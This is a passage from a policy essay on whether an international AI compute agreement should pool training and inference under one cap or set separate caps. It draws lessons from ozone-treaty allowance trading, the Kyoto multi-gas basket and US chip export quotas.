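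The effect of such a tax under a cap depends on the size of the tax. Suppose a kilogram of CFC costs $2 to make and the cap has driven its price up to $5. Producers with free allowances gain $3 per kilogram. A tax of $2 takes most of that gain but leaves the price at $5, because buyers are still competing for the same limited supply. With a tax of $4, producers have to charge at least $6 to cover their costs. Buyers then want less than the cap allows, some allowances go unused, and the tax rather than the cap determines how much CFC companies produce.

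Something close to the second case may have happened. American consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals fell 37%, from 318,000 weighted tonnes in 1989 to 200,000 in 1990, when the treaty required only a freeze on CFCs and did not yet limit halons. The tax started at about $3 per kilogram, similar to EPA's estimates of the average cost of halving CFC use. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the tax had clearly sped up substitution and recycling. EPA agrees that the tax mattered but points out that companies were also responding to the allowance system, the coming phaseout and government help with recycling and substitutes.

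The tax makes the trading system harder to judge, because companies would have cut production for tax reasons even if they could not trade. Still, a company has little reason to convert an allowance unless it is short of the kind it needs, so the conversions to CFC-12 suggest that CFC-12 allowances were scarce in 1992, even if the group as a whole had some to spare.

The tax also made CFCs much more expensive in the United States than in developing countries that could still produce them, so smuggling became a serious problem.

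### European caps on each producer

The European Community used the same weighted totals but put less emphasis on a market. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3322/88* (1988) keeps the treaty's two groups and applies the freeze and later cuts to each producer, relative to its own 1986 level. A producer could change its mix of CFCs freely, as an American company could under the 1988 rule, so these substitutions did not appear as trades.

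European companies had less freedom to exchange production rights. The regulation allowed such transfers only for "industrial rationalization", which meant making production more efficient or covering expected shortages after plant closures. Transfers within a country required advance notice, while those between countries needed approval from the European Commission and the governments concerned. Each producer also had a separate limit on how much it could sell or use within the Community. Producers only had to notify the Commission to transfer these sales and use rights to one another, but the transfer didn't entitle the buyer to produce more. The regulation contains no equivalent of the American deduction.

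From 1991 to 1994, companies made 19 transfers of production quotas within and between European countries. The transfers covered 13% of the Community's permitted production, and all but two were between parts of the same firm. Large companies evidently found it useful to concentrate production in fewer plants, but competitors hardly traded with each other. In Canada, there were very few transfers of CFC and methyl chloroform allowances between 1993 and 1996.

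### HCFC-142b, HCFC-22 and future allowances

A swap of CFC allowances affected only the current year. A later American dispute over HCFCs was about whether a company that exchanges one substance for another also changes the allowances it will receive in future years.

*Arkema Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2010), a decision by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, describes how EPA let companies trade HCFC allowances. In 2003 EPA gave each company a baseline for each HCFC, based on the company's past activity. These baselines determined the company's yearly allowances through 2009. Companies could transfer allowances to other companies or convert them between HCFCs, either for a single year or by changing the baseline. EPA deducted 0.1% from each trade.

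In early 2008 two chemical companies, Arkema and Solvay, asked EPA to convert HCFC-142b allowances into HCFC-22 allowances. They ticked the box for "Baseline Year Allowances" on the agency's form, and EPA approved the requests. It later sent Arkema a table that showed the resulting amounts as the company's current baseline.

The timing mattered because EPA was about to cut the two chemicals at very different rates. Its "worst-first" policy was to phase out the more damaging HCFCs sooner. Under its December 2009 rule, companies would receive 26.1% of their HCFC-22 baseline in 2014 but only 0.47% of their HCFC-142b baseline.

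Without a swap, a company with a baseline of 1,000 kilograms of HCFC-142b would have received 4.7 kilograms in 2014. HCFC-142b has a weight of 0.065 and HCFC-22 a weight of 0.055, so a permanent swap would have given the company an HCFC-22 baseline of about 1,182 kilograms. At 26.1%, that baseline would have given it 308 kilograms in 2014. The company could then have used a one-year swap to turn the 308 kilograms back into about 261 kilograms of HCFC-142b, more than 50 times what it would have received without swapping. These figures ignore the 0.1% deductions, which are too small to change the result.

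The treaty still capped HCFCs as a group, so the country's total could not rise to accommodate the swaps, and EPA would have had to lower the percentage for everyone. It calculated that recognising the swaps would give two companies 38% and 912% more HCFC-22 allowances and every other company 16% fewer. The 2009 rule therefore recognised permanent transfers between companies but not permanent swaps between substances within a company. EPA argued that such swaps would encourage manipulation before each new round of cuts, and that section 607 was best read as allowing swaps for one year at a time.

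Arkema and Solvay sued, and in August 2010 the court ruled for them two to one. The majority held that EPA had approved the swaps as lasting changes and could not undo them. It vacated the retroactive part of the rule. The majority accepted that EPA could forbid permanent swaps in future, and it did not find that they were good policy.

Judge Randolph, who dissented, thought EPA had never promised that the swaps would last beyond 2009. Solvay itself had described them in its requests as a "multi-year transfer for 2008 and 2009". He also described the route back to HCFC-142b, which he saw as a way to escape a 99.6% cut. The majority replied by discussing the agency's past conduct and did not rebut this economic argument.

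Two competitors of Arkema and Solvay, Honeywell and DuPont, then challenged the same swaps. They argued that larger HCFC-22 baselines for their rivals meant smaller allowances for themselves. The D.C. Circuit (2013) agreed that this was a "zero-sum system" but followed its earlier decision. According to Justia's case summary, *Honeywell International, Inc. v. EPA* (2013), EPA had to honour the approved swaps at least as long as it based allowances on companies' past use. EPA (2013) also changed its rules on permanent transfers of HCFC allowances that year.

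The weights correctly equated the ozone damage of the two amounts in the year of the swap, but an HCFC-22 baseline was worth far more in later years because its allowances would shrink more slowly. The treaty avoids this problem because it bases a country's HCFC cap on a fixed past year and applies one schedule to the whole group. The problem arose when EPA set different schedules for substances within the group and let companies move their baselines from one substance to another. A compute agreement would run the same risk if it cut training and inference allowances at different rates and let conversions between them count towards a country's future share.

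## The case for one pool

A single cap on all AI compute would prevent the kind of dispute that Arkema and Solvay had with EPA, because there would be only one type of allowance and one schedule of cuts. But the main arguments for pooling are lower cost and simpler inspection. Each country or company could give up the uses of compute it values least, so a given cap would cost less to meet. A single cap may also be easier to check, since inspectors would only have to count compute and not work out what it was for.

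Economists have already estimated the cost savings from pooling in climate policy, where negotiators put six kinds of greenhouse gas under one limit.

### Equal marginal costs

The marginal cost of a cut, which is the cost of giving up one more unit, usually rises as cuts deepen because people give up the least valuable uses first. Under a single cap, a country can keep making whichever cut is cheapest until the next unit costs the same to give up in every activity, at which point rearranging the cuts saves no more money.

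Suppose a country has to cut its compute by 40 units. For training, the marginal cost in millions of dollars equals the number of units already cut. For inference, it is three times that number. Cutting t units of training and i units of inference then costs:

Cost = t²/2 + 3i²/2

| | Training cut | Inference cut | Marginal cost, training | Marginal cost, inference | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
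| Separate caps, equal cuts | 20 units | 20 units | $20 million | $60 million | $800 million |
| One cap | 30 units | 10 units | $30 million | $30 million | $600 million |

With separate caps, the country pays $60 million for its last unit of inference cuts, although one more unit of training cuts would cost only about $20 million. If it has one cap instead, it cuts ten fewer units of inference and ten more of training, which reduces the total cost by a quarter.

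Separate caps that required cuts of 30 and 10 would also have cost $600 million. But negotiators would have had to know every country's costs in advance to choose those numbers, and they would have had to revise the caps whenever costs changed. A pool leaves the choice to the people who know the costs. If companies can trade allowances, a company whose next cut costs less than the market price of an allowance will make the cut and sell the spare allowance.

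When units have different weights, the cheapest solution equalises marginal cost divided by weight. If a tonne of one gas counts as 20 tonnes of another, it is worth paying up to 20 times as much to avoid emitting a tonne of the first.

The case for one pool assumes that each weighted unit does the same harm. In *Policy Design for International Greenhouse Gas Control*, the legal scholar Wiener uses a similar assumption to defend emissions trading between countries. Wiener argues that a cut in greenhouse gases does the same good wherever it happens, so it might as well happen where it is cheapest.

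### Kyoto's single basket

In the late 1980s, discussion of a climate treaty centred on carbon dioxide from energy. The United States proposed a "comprehensive approach" in 1990. Each country would have one limit on its net emissions of all the major greenhouse gases, weighted by global warming potential, with credit for forests and other "sinks" that absorb carbon.

Besides the argument about cost, Wiener warns in *Designing Global Climate Regulation* that a limit on one gas can increase emissions of another. Burning natural gas releases about half as much carbon dioxide as burning coal for the same energy, so a limit on carbon dioxide alone would encourage power companies to switch to gas. But natural gas is almost pure methane, which is about 20 times as potent per tonne as carbon dioxide. If as little as 6% of it leaks, the leaks cancel the climate benefit of switching. Wiener reports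 that leaks rarely exceeded 2% in the United States but often exceeded 6% in Europe, and especially in Russia. A combined limit would count the leaks and reward companies for repairing them.

Wiener also thinks flexibility helps attract members, because a treaty binds only the countries that join. A country with leaky pipelines and one with inefficient power stations can accept the same kind of limit and meet it in different ways.

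The 1997 Kyoto Protocol put carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and three kinds of industrial gas (HFCs, perfluorocarbons and sulphur hexafluoride) in a single basket. Negotiators settled on this only at the end of the talks. A draft dated 9 December from the UN climate convention's Kyoto conference (UNFCCC 1997) had one limit for the first three gases and left the industrial gases to a later annex. Under that draft, a country that cut one basket by more than its target required could have used the difference in the other. The final text, reproduced in the Dutch government's legal database Overheid.nl, instead limits each country's "aggregate anthropogenic carbon dioxide equivalent emissions" of all the listed gases.

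### How much would the climate pool save?

Reilly, Prinn and colleagues (1999), in *Multi-gas assessment of the Kyoto Protocol*, estimated how much pooling would save the industrialised countries with Kyoto targets. For each region, they ranked the available cuts from cheapest to most expensive and compared the total with the reduction the region would need in 2010. In one case, countries had to meet the full Kyoto target by cutting only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. In another, they could meet the same target by cutting any of the six kinds of gas or planting trees.

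For the United States, the marginal cost was $229 per tonne of carbon equivalent when only carbon dioxide was cut and $150 under the flexible approach. Across all the regions, the yearly cost fell from $161.6 billion to $99.5 billion in 1985 dollars, a saving of 38%. The paper's introduction gives the saving as 60%, and Wiener repeats that number, but just over 60% is the extra cost of cutting only carbon dioxide, as a share of the flexible approach's lower cost.

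Cuts to the other gases were cheap because few people had tried to make them. Energy users already paid for fuel, so they had found many of the easy ways to save it, but releasing nitrous oxide or an industrial by-product usually cost nothing. Reilly, Jacoby and Prinn (2003), in *Multi-gas contributors to global climate change*, estimated that emitters could eliminate 20% to 40% of these gases, but less than 10% of carbon dioxide emissions, for less than $35 per tonne of carbon equivalent. In their model, meeting the American Kyoto target required a carbon price of $370 a ton with carbon dioxide cuts alone and $250 with cuts to all the gases. For a weaker target, holding emissions at their 2000 level, the price fell from $142 to $50.

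*Multi-gas scenarios to stabilize radiative forcing* (van Vuuren, Weyant and de la Chesnaye, 2006) analysed a larger comparison, which involved 18 modelling groups and covered the whole century. Each group that ran the full set of scenarios looked for ways to limit the extra heat trapped in the atmosphere to 4.5 watts per square metre, which corresponds to about 3 °C of eventual warming. The loss of economic output was 30% to 40% smaller when the models could cut every gas. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) reached the same general conclusion, partly from the same comparison.

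These savings are large, but they don't measure the benefit of pooling over separate caps, because each study compares a pool with a policy that cuts only carbon dioxide. A treaty with separate caps for carbon dioxide and methane would also have achieved many of the cheap methane cuts. The savings Wiener cites, 75% for an American target and 80% for India, have the same problem.

American forecasts give a better idea of what separate caps might cost. Forecasts that Reilly and colleagues collected in 2003 had US methane emissions growing by 1% between 1990 and 2010, and emissions of HFCs and other CFC replacements growing by 440%. If each were capped at 7% below its 1990 level, methane would have to fall about 8% below its forecast and the CFC replacements about 83%. Reilly and colleagues considered such equal targets almost certainly uneconomic. Negotiators could set a different target for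 each gas, as the ozone treaty does for its groups, but the result would depend on how well they predicted growth.

The main technical objection to Kyoto's pool concerns its weights, which were supposed to make cuts in different gases equivalent. In the 1999 study, Reilly and colleagues also modelled two much stricter policies with the same weighted emissions through 2100, one cutting all the gases and the other only carbon dioxide. In the model, warming by 2100 was about 0.5 °C above the 1990 level with cuts to all the gases and about 1.1 °C with cuts to carbon dioxide alone. One problem is timing, since methane lasts only about a decade in the atmosphere and late cuts in it soon affect the temperature. Eckaus (1992) went further, arguing that global warming potentials should not be used in policy because they ignore how the cost of extra warming changes over time.

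Defenders of the pool reply that leaving a gas out is worse than weighting it badly. As Wiener points out, a treaty that leaves out methane in effect gives it a weight of zero. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to limit only carbon dioxide, but a weaker one to someone who wants a separate cap on each gas, because separate caps would cover methane too, without anyone having to compare it with other gases.

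### From gases to compute

The cost argument also applies to a country with a limited compute budget. With separate caps, a country without a large AI developer might leave most of its training units unused while its hospitals and businesses ran short of inference. With a pool, it could use its whole budget for whatever it needed.

Trade between countries could solve part of this problem without a pool. The country could sell its training units and buy inference units, if another country had some to spare. For greenhouse gases, Wiener reports estimates that emissions trading among industrialised countries would lower the cost of meeting the Kyoto targets by 30% to 50%. Those savings come from differences between countries, not from pooling different gases, so a fair estimate of what a compute pool would save should compare it with separate caps that allow international trade.

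The assumption of equal harm is harder to defend for compute than for greenhouse gases. A country could use its whole pool on one training run, which may be more dangerous than the same compute spread over millions of chatbot answers. A supporter of pooling could reply that the agreement should also forbid any single run above a certain size. Combining a pool with a per-run limit makes sense if the danger lies mainly in the biggest runs, but it is less convincing if a FLOP of training is riskier than a FLOP of inference whatever the size of the run.

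Christoph's February 2026 World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes another way to account for unequal risk. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute for those runs in a given period, and issue permits that developers can trade. Independent evaluations would help set a risk multiplier for each developer, so that a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of compute than one with weak safeguards. Random audits and escalating penalties would make compliance cheaper than evasion.

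Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It needs permits for 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if its multiplier is 0.8, or 3 × 10²⁶ if its multiplier is 1.5. Better safeguards save the developer money, which is the purpose of the scheme, but they also loosen the limit on raw compute. If the regulator issues permits for 10²⁷ FLOP and every developer earns a multiplier of 0.8, together they can use 1.25 × 10²⁷.

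Christoph's scheme puts developers under a shared cap, but the cap covers only high-stakes training runs and leaves out inference. Bornstein and Bedi's allowances do the reverse. By Wiener's reasoning about coal and gas, either scheme would encourage companies to move compute to the uncapped use. A single cap on both training and inference would remove that incentive, but its designers would have to decide how much a unit of inference should count against the cap.

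Christoph concedes that compute is not itself harm, that developers may split up their runs to stay below the threshold, and that carbon markets took years to work properly. The European Union issued too many carbon permits at first, and their price crashed. It later tightened the cap, and emissions covered by its market have fallen by about 47%. Christoph also points out that regulators require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets despite similar problems with measurement and gaming, and concludes that an imperfect price is better than none. That is a reasonable case for trying permits, but lower multipliers would save developers a great deal of money, so they would have a strong reason to lobby for them. The regulator would also have to set the multipliers before training, when there is no finished model to evaluate.

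### The American chip quotas

The United States came close to operating a pooled limit in 2025. That January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, issued the AI Diffusion rule. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The first tier, the United States and 18 close allies, faced few restrictions, and the third, which included China and Russia, faced the tightest. Most other countries were in the second tier, where each received a quota of chips.

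BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), a score that it calculates for each chip and then adds up:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent a number. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each operation counts half as much, so the score stays the same.

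According to the law firm Perkins Coie, each quota was 790 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so each quota allowed about 50,000 H100s. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a figure of 49,901 through 2027 from the think tank CSIS. At full speed, that many chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations a year. The quota counted chips regardless of use, so a country could use them for training, inference or specialised models in any proportion.

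But it did not cover every chip in the country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that companies could apply for "validated end user" status, which required strict security measures. Chips sent to a validated company did not count towards the country's quota. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, gives the limits for these companies and for small orders.

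| Type of purchase in a second-tier country | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s | Counted towards the country's quota? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licensed exports, through 2027 | 790 million for the whole country | 50,000 | Yes |
| Small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | No |
| A nationally validated company, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million per company in each country | 320,000 | No |

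One validated company could therefore have held more than six times the country's entire quota of computing power. The rule pooled the uses of compute but gave trusted buyers their own limits. Besides limiting chips, it separately controlled the export of certain advanced AI models, using a threshold based on compute, as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) notes.

TPP is an imperfect common unit because it measures only peak arithmetic. A chip's speed at running a large language model often depends more on how fast it can read from memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, so a country that filled its quota with H200s could have done more inference than one that filled the same quota with H100s. Still, a rough score is better than counting all chips as equal, and the climate weights are usually defended in the same way. A chip's score is also easy to calculate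 from its specifications, which limits the room for argument.

CSIS raised a different concern, that better hardware would in effect shrink the quotas over time. A quota of 790 million TPP covers fewer chips as each chip gets faster. The total computing power it allows stays the same, but falls further behind what countries without a quota can build.

The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025. Most of its requirements were not due to apply until the middle of that month, so there is no evidence on how countries would have divided their quotas. The department later denied planning to bring the rule back, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

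American policy has since moved towards decisions about particular chips and sales. A January 2026 rule allows case-by-case exports to China of the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* reports that to qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP, once used to measure a country's total, is now used to help decide whether a single chip is eligible, and the memory limit covers part of what TPP misses. The think tank IFP cites reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million H200s by January. Together, those chips would have about 40 times the computing power of a second-tier country's quota under the old rule.

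A national pool that counts chips only by location would have another gap, because a country could stay within its limit at home while its companies rented chips abroad and used them over the internet. The agreement would have to assign rented compute to either the host or the customer, so inspectors would need to know who is using the chips, even if not why.

### Counting compute without classifying it

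The other main argument for a pool is that it is easier to enforce. Christoph notes that data centres already meter and bill for compute, and that cloud companies track its use by the hour. A regulator can check such quantities more objectively than it can judge a model's capabilities. An inspector enforcing a single cap needs to know how many chips a country has or how many operations they performed. Separate caps also require the inspector to distinguish training from inference, which can be hard.

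Proposals for AI agreements already rely heavily on counting chips. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track chip production. Only three would have inspectors rerun declared workloads to check what the chips had done. A pooled cap could use the registries and production records that most of these proposals call for.

But many of the same proposals also ban training above a certain size. To enforce such a ban, inspectors have to find out what chips are doing even under a pooled cap, which weakens the claim that pooling avoids disputes about use. A pooled cap would still limit a country's total compute if those inspections failed. A country with 50,000 H100s could mislabel all its work and still not exceed 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations a year.

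A cap on chips is the simplest kind of pool to check, but it gives up some of the savings. A chip that sits idle counts as much as one that runs all day, so a hospital that needs many chips for one hour a day uses as much of the cap as a developer that trains on the same number around the clock. Renting chips by the hour would reduce the waste. A budget of operations would count only the computing each user does, but inspectors would need trustworthy meters as well as a list of chips.

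Koopmanschap and Barten list no policy from the eight proposals that would give each country a single compute budget to divide between training, inference and specialised models. The closest is a cap on chip production, proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues, since fewer chips mean less compute for every purpose. But a production cap limits only new chips and does not by itself determine how much compute each country may have. The comparison excludes proposals that introduce only one policy, so a pooled draft may exist elsewhere. Barnett's limit on the combined speed of an actor's chips would pool training and inference, but it is an idea for domestic or international policy, not treaty text.

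## The case for separate baskets

A single cap can hide damage if its weights are wrong, as with the lakeside town's solvents. Separate caps reduce that risk by fixing more of the mix in advance. They can also help with enforcement, because a country can't use poor measurements of one activity to hide a breach in another.

### What one ozone cap would have allowed

The ozone treaty never put all its substances in a single basket. In *Limitations of single-basket trading*, Daniel, Solomon and colleagues (2012) considered what might have happened if it had let countries trade them all against one another. They concluded that this could have put the treaty's early success at risk, because the same controlled total could have led to different amounts of ozone loss.

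Ozone depletion potentials (ODPs) compare the damage that gases do over their whole time in the atmosphere, but some gases do that damage much sooner than others. Methyl chloroform, a solvent with an ODP of 0.1, lasts about five years in the air, while CFC-12 lasts about a century. Suppose a country gives up one tonne of CFC-12 and makes ten tonnes of methyl chloroform instead, which leaves its ODP-weighted total unchanged. If each gas does damage in proportion to how much of it remains, the methyl chloroform does 86% of its damage in the first ten years and the CFC-12 less than 10%. The swap therefore multiplies the damage in the first decade by about nine and reduces it later. The treaty rules out this swap because it puts methyl chloroform in a group of its own.

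Daniel and colleagues also examined climate policy and found that a fast phase-out leaves less ambiguity than a slow one. Suppose a cap starts at 100 weighted units a year and falls steadily to zero. It allows about 1,000 units in all if the decline takes 20 years, and about 500 if it takes ten. If the least harmful mix of substances does 1 unit of damage per weighted unit and the most harmful does 1.6, total damage lies between 1,000 and 1,600 on the slow schedule and between 500 and 800 on the fast one. The range is half as wide because producers have half as many weighted units to divide among substances.

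This matters for compute because governments might keep a cap in place for decades without ever lowering it to zero, and the ambiguity would last as long as the cap.

The climate calculation leaves out technological and economic constraints, so it covers the outcomes that a cap permits, including some that companies would probably never choose. Daniel and colleagues recommend weighing the flexibility of a single basket against the extra uncertainty for each set of policies, and they don't claim that separate baskets are always better.

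### The range of harm under a cap

The same reasoning applies to any weighted cap. Let x be the amount of each item, w its legal weight and h the true harm from one unit. If people use the whole cap, the weighted total equals the cap, C. The true harm is:

H = h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + … + hₙxₙ

Each item does h/w units of harm for every weighted unit it takes up. Harm is lowest if people use the whole cap for the item with the smallest h/w, and highest if they use it all for the item with the largest:

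C × (smallest h/w) ≤ H ≤ C × (largest h/w)

If the weights are exactly proportional to harm, every ratio is the same and the range shrinks to one value. With separate caps, the formula applies to each basket, and the total range is the sum of the results. If the separate caps sum to C, splitting a pool can narrow the range but never widen it.

The original ozone caps show roughly how large the effect is. Applied to 1985 production, they would eventually have allowed 454,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 130,000 of halons, or 584,000 in all. Suppose every legal weight is right except halon-1301's, which is 10 but should be 16, the top of Sheinson's range. Halon-1301 then has a ratio of 1.6 and everything else has a ratio of 1.

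| Caps | Least harm (tonnes of CFC-11 equivalent) | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| One pool | 584,000 | 934,000 |
| CFCs and halons capped separately | 584,000 | 662,000 |
| Each chemical capped separately, with halons at 1985 levels | 644,000 | 644,000 |

Splitting the pool into two groups removes more than three-quarters of the range of possible ozone damage. The worst case under the pool is far-fetched, since the world would have to make no CFCs and nearly six times as much halon-1301 as it did in 1985. But even a modest shift towards halon-1301 would have done damage that didn't show up in the official totals.

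Separate caps make harm more predictable, but not always smaller. Here, capping each chemical leads to more harm than the best outcome under the pool. How much harm a pool leads to depends on what people choose to make. They will favour whatever is worth most to them per allowance, and if those items are also the most harmful for their weight, harm will tend towards the upper end of what the pool allows. There is no obvious reason to expect this with CFCs, but it is quite likely with compute, because the training runs that produce the most capable models can be both the most profitable and the most dangerous.

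Suppose a pooled cap lets a country use 100 units of compute, all weighted equally. If a unit of inference does 1 unit of harm and a unit of training does 5, the harm from using all 100 units can range from 100 to 500. Separate caps of 40 for training and 60 for inference would limit it to 260. If a unit of training does 20 units of harm, the worst case rises to 2,000 under the pool but only 860 under the separate caps. Separate caps are therefore more useful as insurance when the relative harm of training is more uncertain.

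This suggests pooling items whose relative harm is well understood and separating those whose relative harm is in doubt. Two items that look quite different can still belong in the same basket if the exchange rate between them is reliable.

The formula assumes that harm is linear, so each unit does the same harm regardless of what else people produce. Chlorine and bromine don't fit this assumption, and compute may fit it even less well. One training run of 10²⁷ FLOP may be much more dangerous than a thousand runs of 10²⁴, although the totals are equal. A separate cap on total training compute would treat both cases the same.

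The harms from training and inference may also multiply, since a dangerous model does nothing until someone runs it. If harm were the product of the two amounts, a pool of 100 units would allow the most harm when split evenly, at 50 × 50 = 2,500. Caps of 40 and 60 would lower that maximum only to 2,400, while caps of 10 for training and 90 for inference would lower it to 900. Separate caps would then do little good unless at least one was tight.

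### Enforcement and the weakest part

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that Kyoto put all its gases and sectors under one limit to save money, and that enforcement of such a system may depend on its weakest part. This argument for separation doesn't rely on the weights.

Kyoto's penalties were weak. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 in the next period. But the next period's limit needed that country's consent, so it could hold out for a looser one and cancel out the penalty. Other members could also suspend its right to trade emission permits, but suspending a large seller would raise the price of permits, and the countries that bought them would have reason to object. In 2005 Canada's emissions were 30% above its Kyoto target, and its government had given up on meeting the target.

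The ozone treaty had a more credible threat. It banned trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products containing them, and countries joined without anyone having to impose the ban. Barrett doubts that a similar ban would work for a treaty covering all greenhouse gases. Almost every product takes energy to make, and making two identical products can produce very different emissions. Sanctions broad enough to hurt might also start a trade war, so countries might not believe the threat.

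A narrower agreement can use the structure of one industry. Barrett's best example is aluminium. Twelve countries made 82% of the world's supply, ten companies made more than half, and the industry used only two smelting technologies. Members of an aluminium agreement would want to keep out cheap metal from non-members anyway, so their threat of a trade ban would be credible. Electricity rarely crosses borders, so Barrett would leave power stations mainly to national governments. The result would be a set of linked agreements, each enforced in the way that suits it. Barrett also thinks Kyoto's three kinds of industrial gas might have done better under a separate agreement modelled on the ozone treaty.

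The comparison with the ozone treaty is weaker evidence than it first appears. Barrett acknowledges that ozone was an easier problem, because the benefits of acting were large compared with the costs and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. The ozone treaty is also a single agreement covering many groups of substances, so its success supports separate caps more than separate treaties.

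Separate caps can keep poor measurement of one kind of compute from weakening the limit on another. Suppose inspectors can measure a country's training compute to within 2% and its inference compute to within 20%. With a training cap of 40 units and an inference cap of 60, the country could exceed the first by about 0.8 units and the second by about 12 before inspectors could be sure of a breach. With a pooled cap of 100, it could still exceed the total by about 12.8 units, but it could use all of that excess for training.

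This example assumes that inspectors can measure the two uses separately. If their meters count operations but don't show what they are for, the total is more reliable than the figure for either use, and the boundary between the caps is the hardest part to verify. Barrett's argument therefore supports separate caps only where at least one category is easier to check on its own.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

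The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism let rich countries meet their targets partly by paying for emission cuts in developing countries. It credited each cut according to the gas's global warming potential. HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, has such a high potential that destroying one tonne earned more than 10,000 credits. At €10 a credit, those would be worth over €100,000.

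In the scheme's early years, most of the emission cuts involved HFCs. Barrett cites the legal scholar Michael Wara, who calculated that simply paying to eliminate these emissions would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits. By comparison, the fund that pays for developing countries' compliance with the ozone treaty had received a total of $2.27 billion by July 2007.

Wara found that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. This gave them a reason to make more refrigerant so they could destroy more of the by-product. The refrigerant is an HCFC, which damages the ozone layer, so credits under the climate treaty rewarded production that the ozone treaty was meant to end.

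Supporters of pooling can reply that the credits paid for cheap cuts that few factories had bothered to make, and that the perverse incentive arose because the factories were in countries without caps. Under a cap, a factory gains nothing by generating an extra tonne of HFC-23 and then destroying it. But a cap doesn't prevent overpayment. When all cuts earn the same price per weighted tonne, anyone who can make a cut for almost nothing keeps nearly the whole price as profit.

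Some campaigners still object to linking the ozone treaty to carbon markets. *Carbon Trading Imperils the Climate Protection Legacy*, a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), warns of perverse incentives and poor accounting if companies can sell credits for destroying ozone-depleting substances and HFCs. HFC-23 has its own rules, but concerns about it remain. EIA's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) refers to reports of record HFC-23 concentrations in the atmosphere and questions whether the treaty's controls are adequate.

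A compute agreement could create the same incentive if it gave credits for closing data centres in countries outside the cap. A company might build one there to earn credits for closing it.

### Separate targets for methane

Methane makes up a much larger share of emissions than HFC-23, and its weighting against carbon dioxide depends heavily on the period chosen. A tonne of methane warms the planet about 80 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 20 years, about 28 times as much over 100 years and about 8 times as much over 500. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave figures for all three periods, and Kyoto's negotiators chose 100 years.

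Suppose a cap allows 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, using the 100-year weight. A country could emit 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide or about 36 tonnes of methane. That methane would cause as much warming as roughly 2,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, or 290 tonnes over 500 years. The weight is correct for 100 years, but no one can tell from the total how warm the planet will be in 20 years.

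*We must re-evaluate assumptions about carbon trading for effective climate change mitigation* (Pfadt-Trilling and Fortier, 2024) therefore rejects the assumption that greenhouse gases are interchangeable and calls for a separate target for each gas. Others want to keep the combined target but with more detail. *Indicate separate contributions of long-lived and short-lived greenhouse gases in emission targets* (Allen, Peters and colleagues, 2022), by a group of 33 scientists, asks governments to state how much of each target comes from long-lived gases and how much from short-lived ones. This would let scientists work out the warming while still letting countries exchange one gas for another. *Path to net zero is critical to climate outcome* goes further and recommends interim targets for short-lived and long-lived gases on the way to a combined target of net zero.

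Defenders of pooling mainly reply that imperfect weights may not raise costs much. Sarofim and Giordano's *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates* describes a modelling study that looked for the cheapest way to meet a climate target for 2100 under different weights. Costs under 20-year and 100-year weights were within 4% of each other, although methane's weight differs between the two by a factor of almost three. Using 500-year weights raised the cost by 18%. These differences are small compared with the savings of 30% to 40% that van Vuuren and colleagues' comparison found in models that cut all gases rather than carbon dioxide alone.

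Sarofim and Giordano caution that the design of such a test can determine its result. This one held the climate outcome fixed and compared costs, so the model could adjust emissions to compensate for a bad weight. Daniel and colleagues held the cap fixed and compared outcomes. A government that keeps measuring the temperature and adjusting its cap is closer to the first case, while a treaty that sets caps decades ahead is closer to the second. An agreement on compute is also closer to the second, because no instrument measures AI risk the way a thermometer measures warming.

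It is also unclear which approach would attract more countries. Wiener argues that flexibility makes a treaty easier to join. *Do methane emissions converge?* suggests that a separate methane agreement might attract more members by sparing them the uncertainty of converting methane into carbon dioxide equivalents. It reports that disagreement over how to treat methane contributed to the failure of talks on emissions trading in Madrid in 2019. *Ensuring that offsets and other internationally transferred mitigation outcomes contribute effectively* considers two baskets the most robust way to track progress towards a temperature goal, but raises concern about their potential cost.

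### Separate limits in AI proposals

Two AI proposals from 2025 set different limits for different kinds of computation. Both are meant to prevent superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). Neither caps the total computation a country or company may use in a year.

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes two separate limits on compute. One would cap the total compute behind any output of an AI model at 10²⁷ FLOP, counting both training and the inference that produced the output. The other would cap a running system at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about the speed of 100,000 H100s.

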